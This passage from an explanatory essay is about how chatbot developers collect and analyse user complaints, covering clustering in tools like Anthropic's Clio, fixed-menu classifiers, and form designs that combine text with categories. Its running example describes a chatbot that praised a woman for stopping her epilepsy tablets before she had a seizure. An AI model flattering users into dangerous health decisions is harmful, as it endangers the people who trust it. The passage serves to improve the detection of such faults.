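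Clustering can hide a rare complaint even if the summary preserves it. K-means has no residual category, so it puts every report in the nearest cluster, much as a person facing a menu picks the closest option. It places the cluster centres to minimize the total squared distance from reports to their nearest centre. Suppose ten odd complaints each lie at a squared distance of 1 from the nearest centre. Giving them their own centre would reduce the total by at most 10. Splitting a cluster of 1,000 ordinary complaints would reduce it by 20, and so be the better use of a centre, if the split cut each complaint's squared distance by just 0.02. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can group rare topics badly.

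The title may then describe only what most of the cluster has in common. When reviewers rejected titles for clusters of conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged, it was most often because the title described the type of harm too generically.

Privacy rules remove still more information. In one test, about 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. Summarising them reduced this to about 1.5%, and none of the final cluster descriptions contained such information. But the minimum cluster size also removes small groups of reports about a new fault. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives the example of removing clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum size and the final privacy check, and restricts the results to a few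 authorised staff. Even then, Tamkin and colleagues say the system isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

A classifier that has to choose from a fixed list has the same limit as a menu, whether it is MIT's incident classifier or a chatbot developer's own. Russo and colleagues' system has a similar limit because it always ranks known incidents. The researchers tested it only on reports that matched a known incident. An editor could set a minimum similarity score and read any report whose best match falls below it. A classifier could likewise be allowed to answer "none of these" and describe what doesn't fit.

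The question in Clio's first step matters just as much, because it determines which conversations are grouped together. Complaints about flattery will be spread across clusters on medicine, money and education if the model summarises the topic, but may be in the same cluster if it summarises how the chatbot responded to the user's plan. An analyst has to think of asking that second question, but can ask it months later if the developer has kept the text.

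### Forms that use both

Most of these losses affect either text or categories more than the other, so a form that uses both can avoid many of them.

| Design | What it keeps | What it can still lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text first, then a category | The reporter's account before a menu has influenced it | Reports from people who won't write |
| A category with an optional comment | A count of everyone's complaints and details from some people | Details from people who skip the comment |
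| A follow-up question from a language model | Facts the reporter wouldn't have thought to mention | Facts the model doesn't ask about |
| Several categories and a severity rating | Unusual combinations, and how serious the case is | Anything that none of the options describes |
| An "other" option that somebody reads | Problems that reporters recognise as unlisted | Problems filed under the closest option |
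| Stored text beside the codes | The chance to recode old reports | Facts that nobody wrote down |

With a text-first form, the woman might write, "It said it was proud of me for stopping my epilepsy tablets. Five days later I had a seizure." Software could suggest the category "dangerous health advice", and she could confirm or correct it. The developer could then count the case and would also have her description of the praise. She probably wouldn't mention the spring conversation, in which the same chatbot had urged her to speak to a doctor, because she has no reason to think it matters.

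A language model could then ask her, "What did you do after reading the answer?" and "Has the chatbot ever answered a similar question differently?" Her replies might reveal that she never phoned her doctor and that the chatbot has changed since spring. Neither question mentions flattery, because if the model asked whether the chatbot had flattered her, she might say yes just because it had suggested the idea. The developer should also ask everybody the same questions, at least at first. Otherwise, reports of changed behaviour could rise just because the model had started asking about it more often.

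The malaria trials suggest that the benefit may be modest. Interviews of one to two hours after the checklist added few reports. But those interviews weren't about software, and an engineer may need a fact that no checklist mentions.

If the woman won't write anything, letting her choose several categories would still help. A menu of 14 options carries at most 3.8 bits if she has to pick one, but up to 14 bits if she can tick as many as she likes. Suppose 400 people tick "health" in a typical week, and four of them also tick "wrong tone". If a new fault leads ten more people to tick both, nobody will notice the "health" total rising to 410, but the number who tick both will rise from 4 to 14, which would happen by chance about once in 13,000 weeks. A developer who watched all 91 possible pairs of options at a similar threshold would get a false alarm only every few years.

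This works only if people tick both boxes. If half of them tick just "health", the count for the pair rises only to 9. Each pair would reach that count by chance about one week in 47, so the fault would be hard to distinguish from the false alarms. A severity rating would help with the most serious cases, because someone could read every complaint that mentions an injury, even if there were only a few.

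Developers should read the "other" complaints too, but the survey about jobs suggests that many people with an unlisted problem will choose a listed option instead. Developers can look for these people's complaints by reading a random sample from every category. Reading 40 of the 410 "health" complaints, at four minutes each, would take less than three hours. This would give them about a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one of the ten new cases, but only about a one-in-four chance of seeing two or more. A single strange complaint is easy to dismiss, so developers should list the ones they can't explain and compare the lists from week to week.

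Storing the text lets the developer recode old complaints, as the incident databases do, and find out when the flattery began. But the developer then has to keep complaints that describe people's illnesses, jobs and families. Deleting names, restricting access and deleting the text after a fixed period all reduce the privacy risk, but a developer who deletes the text after three months can't use it to look for changes that happened before then.
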